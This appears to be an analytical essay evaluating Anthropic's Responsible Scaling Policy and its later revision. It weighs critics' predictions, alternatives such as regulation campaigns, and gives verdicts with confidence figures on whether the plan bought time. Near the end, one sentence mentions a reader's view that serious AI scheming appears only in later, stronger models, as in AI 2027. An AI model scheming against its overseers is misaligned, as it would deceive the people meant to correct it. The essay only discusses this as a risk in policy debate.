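Critics worried mainly that RSPs would look stronger than they were. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) wrote that the policies let companies oversell and underdeliver, and that he expected the whole framework to do harm by default. He proposed building on established risk management methods instead, and renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Another group accused safety researchers of praising RSPs in public while privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop.

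The worry about overselling turned out to be largely right. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He cites an exchange in which Hubinger answered a doubt about when Anthropic would actually pause by pointing to the policy's clear conditions. Hubinger replies that he was describing the policy, not promising that it would never change. Habryka compares this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes the promise under a clause in its privacy policy. An outsider who had read the whole policy could have known that Anthropic might revise it, but would have needed unusual suspicion to discount what its staff were saying.

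The prediction that RSPs would do harm by default is much less well supported. Critics feared that voluntary policies would distract from regulation, but the first American laws on catastrophic AI risk drew on those policies.

Anthropic's reasons for the revision mostly pass the usual tests for excuses. METR had warned in 2023 that evaluations might fail to give reliable early signs of danger, and Christiano had warned about the security goals. The company also had a written escape clause, but in 2023 it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, from October 2024, widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Because these problems were known beforehand, the company could have prepared for them in the first version instead of rewriting the policy two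 and a half years later.

### What else people could have done

Calling for an immediate pause was feasible but unlikely to succeed. Another option was to ask governments for tools to manage the danger, short of a pause. *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (Larsen, 2023) recommended giving governments a clear view of AI development and the power to slow or stop it. Larsen published it three days before Anthropic released its first RSP, so the option was available at the time.

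Habryka wishes more people had worked on measures that slow AI directly, such as making companies liable for the harm their AI causes, or limiting new data centres. He cites SB 1047, the failed California bill, as the closest to a success. It is a weaker example than he suggests, because the bill was also partly about safety testing. Karnofsky has seen almost no political support for slowing AI down, and more for rules built around tests. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original RSP implied, because researchers would have lost the chance to learn from stronger models.

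Some evidence suggests that politicians would have listened. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 of them now support its campaign on binding regulation and superintelligence. *The bottleneck is political will not research* (2026) estimates that most of the world's most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the problem. But signing up to a campaign is easy for a lawmaker, and few frontier AI companies are based in Britain.

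As a made-up example, suppose strict regulation is worth 10 and good company policies without it are worth 1. A planner in autumn 2023 thinks working on RSPs has a 20 percent chance of leading to strict regulation, so its expected value is 2.8 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1). If she campaigns for laws instead and fails, she gets nothing, so the campaign is better only if its chance of success is above 28 percent. Strict regulation didn't come, so today we see the 1 that RSPs produced. We can't see whether a campaign would have produced 10 or nothing.

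A more honest RSP would have needed the smallest change of all the alternatives. In 2023 Anthropic could have separated what it would do alone from what it wanted the whole industry to do, as it did in 2026. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how people would treat later changes. Anthropic controlled the text, so nobody could have stopped it from making this change. The filters would probably still have been built, since they were an achievable goal. But the policy might have drawn less attention from other companies and legislators, because a modest policy is easier to ignore.

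### A verdict on each question

The confidence figures below are rough judgements of how likely each verdict is to survive a closer look.

| Question | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Were the forecasts accurate? | Partly. Progress was hard to stop and weak AI was useful, but political support and clear tests didn't come | 80% |
| Did the actors carry it out? | Partly. Companies adopted policies and Anthropic activated ASL-3, but most policies were weak and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment | 90% |
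| Did it have the intended effect? | It bought little or no time | 85% |
| Was it a good choice at the time? | Conditional commitments were worth trying, but it was a mistake to present them as binding and to give direct work on regulation so little | 60% |

The verdict on effects would be more favorable if it covered everything the plan achieved. It is about 75 percent likely that RSPs led to better safeguards at Anthropic and contributed to the disclosure laws. Neither effect is buying time in the post's sense, though both might help if governments become more willing to act.

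The last verdict depends on the date. In autumn 2023 the defenders had good reason to expect governments to follow. According to *Have we already lost?*, AI governance already looked much harder after the American election of November 2024. In early 2025 a reviewer of Hubinger's essay saw no likely way to get reasonable policies at 80 percent of companies in time, and noted that Anthropic itself had not yet written its requirements for ASL-4. Starting the plan was therefore easier to defend than relying on it through 2025.

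### Where careful judges could disagree

Whether the plan's effects count as a success depends on whose account of its aims a judge accepts. The plan was a modest success by Karnofsky's goals, which didn't centre on a pause, but a failure by the post's. METR's essay partly supports both accounts, since it describes halting development when dangerous capabilities appear but calls RSPs only a first step.

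Judges could also disagree about the revision. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic could pause and fall behind, invoke its escape clause and have a motive to play down the risk, or drop the commitment openly, and they prefer the last. A judge who cares more about whether companies can make believable promises might answer that the damage was done in 2023, when the company let people think the promise was firm. Karnofsky has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or who made important decisions because of those promises. Such accounts, with dates and messages, would settle part of the argument.

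The hardest disagreement is about what the failure means for the future. In the third part of the post, the writer argues that the cause isn't lost. The American public is sceptical of AI, government safety institutes still exist, and rapid progress has made abstract dangers concrete, such as models that can exploit weaknesses in software. European governments may now be more willing to defy Washington. Anthropic has also become a competitor for the lead, which the writer counts as good news. One reader doubted that current models' good behaviour was a reason for hope, because in *AI 2027* too, serious scheming appears only in later, stronger models.

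Anthropic's success makes it plausible again to buy time in the less attractive way, by getting far enough ahead to slow down. It also gives the company a reason to keep racing. Karnofsky has a private document describing when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, and he says he may publish a version. If he does so before Anthropic has a large lead, outsiders will be able to check whether the company uses that lead to slow down.
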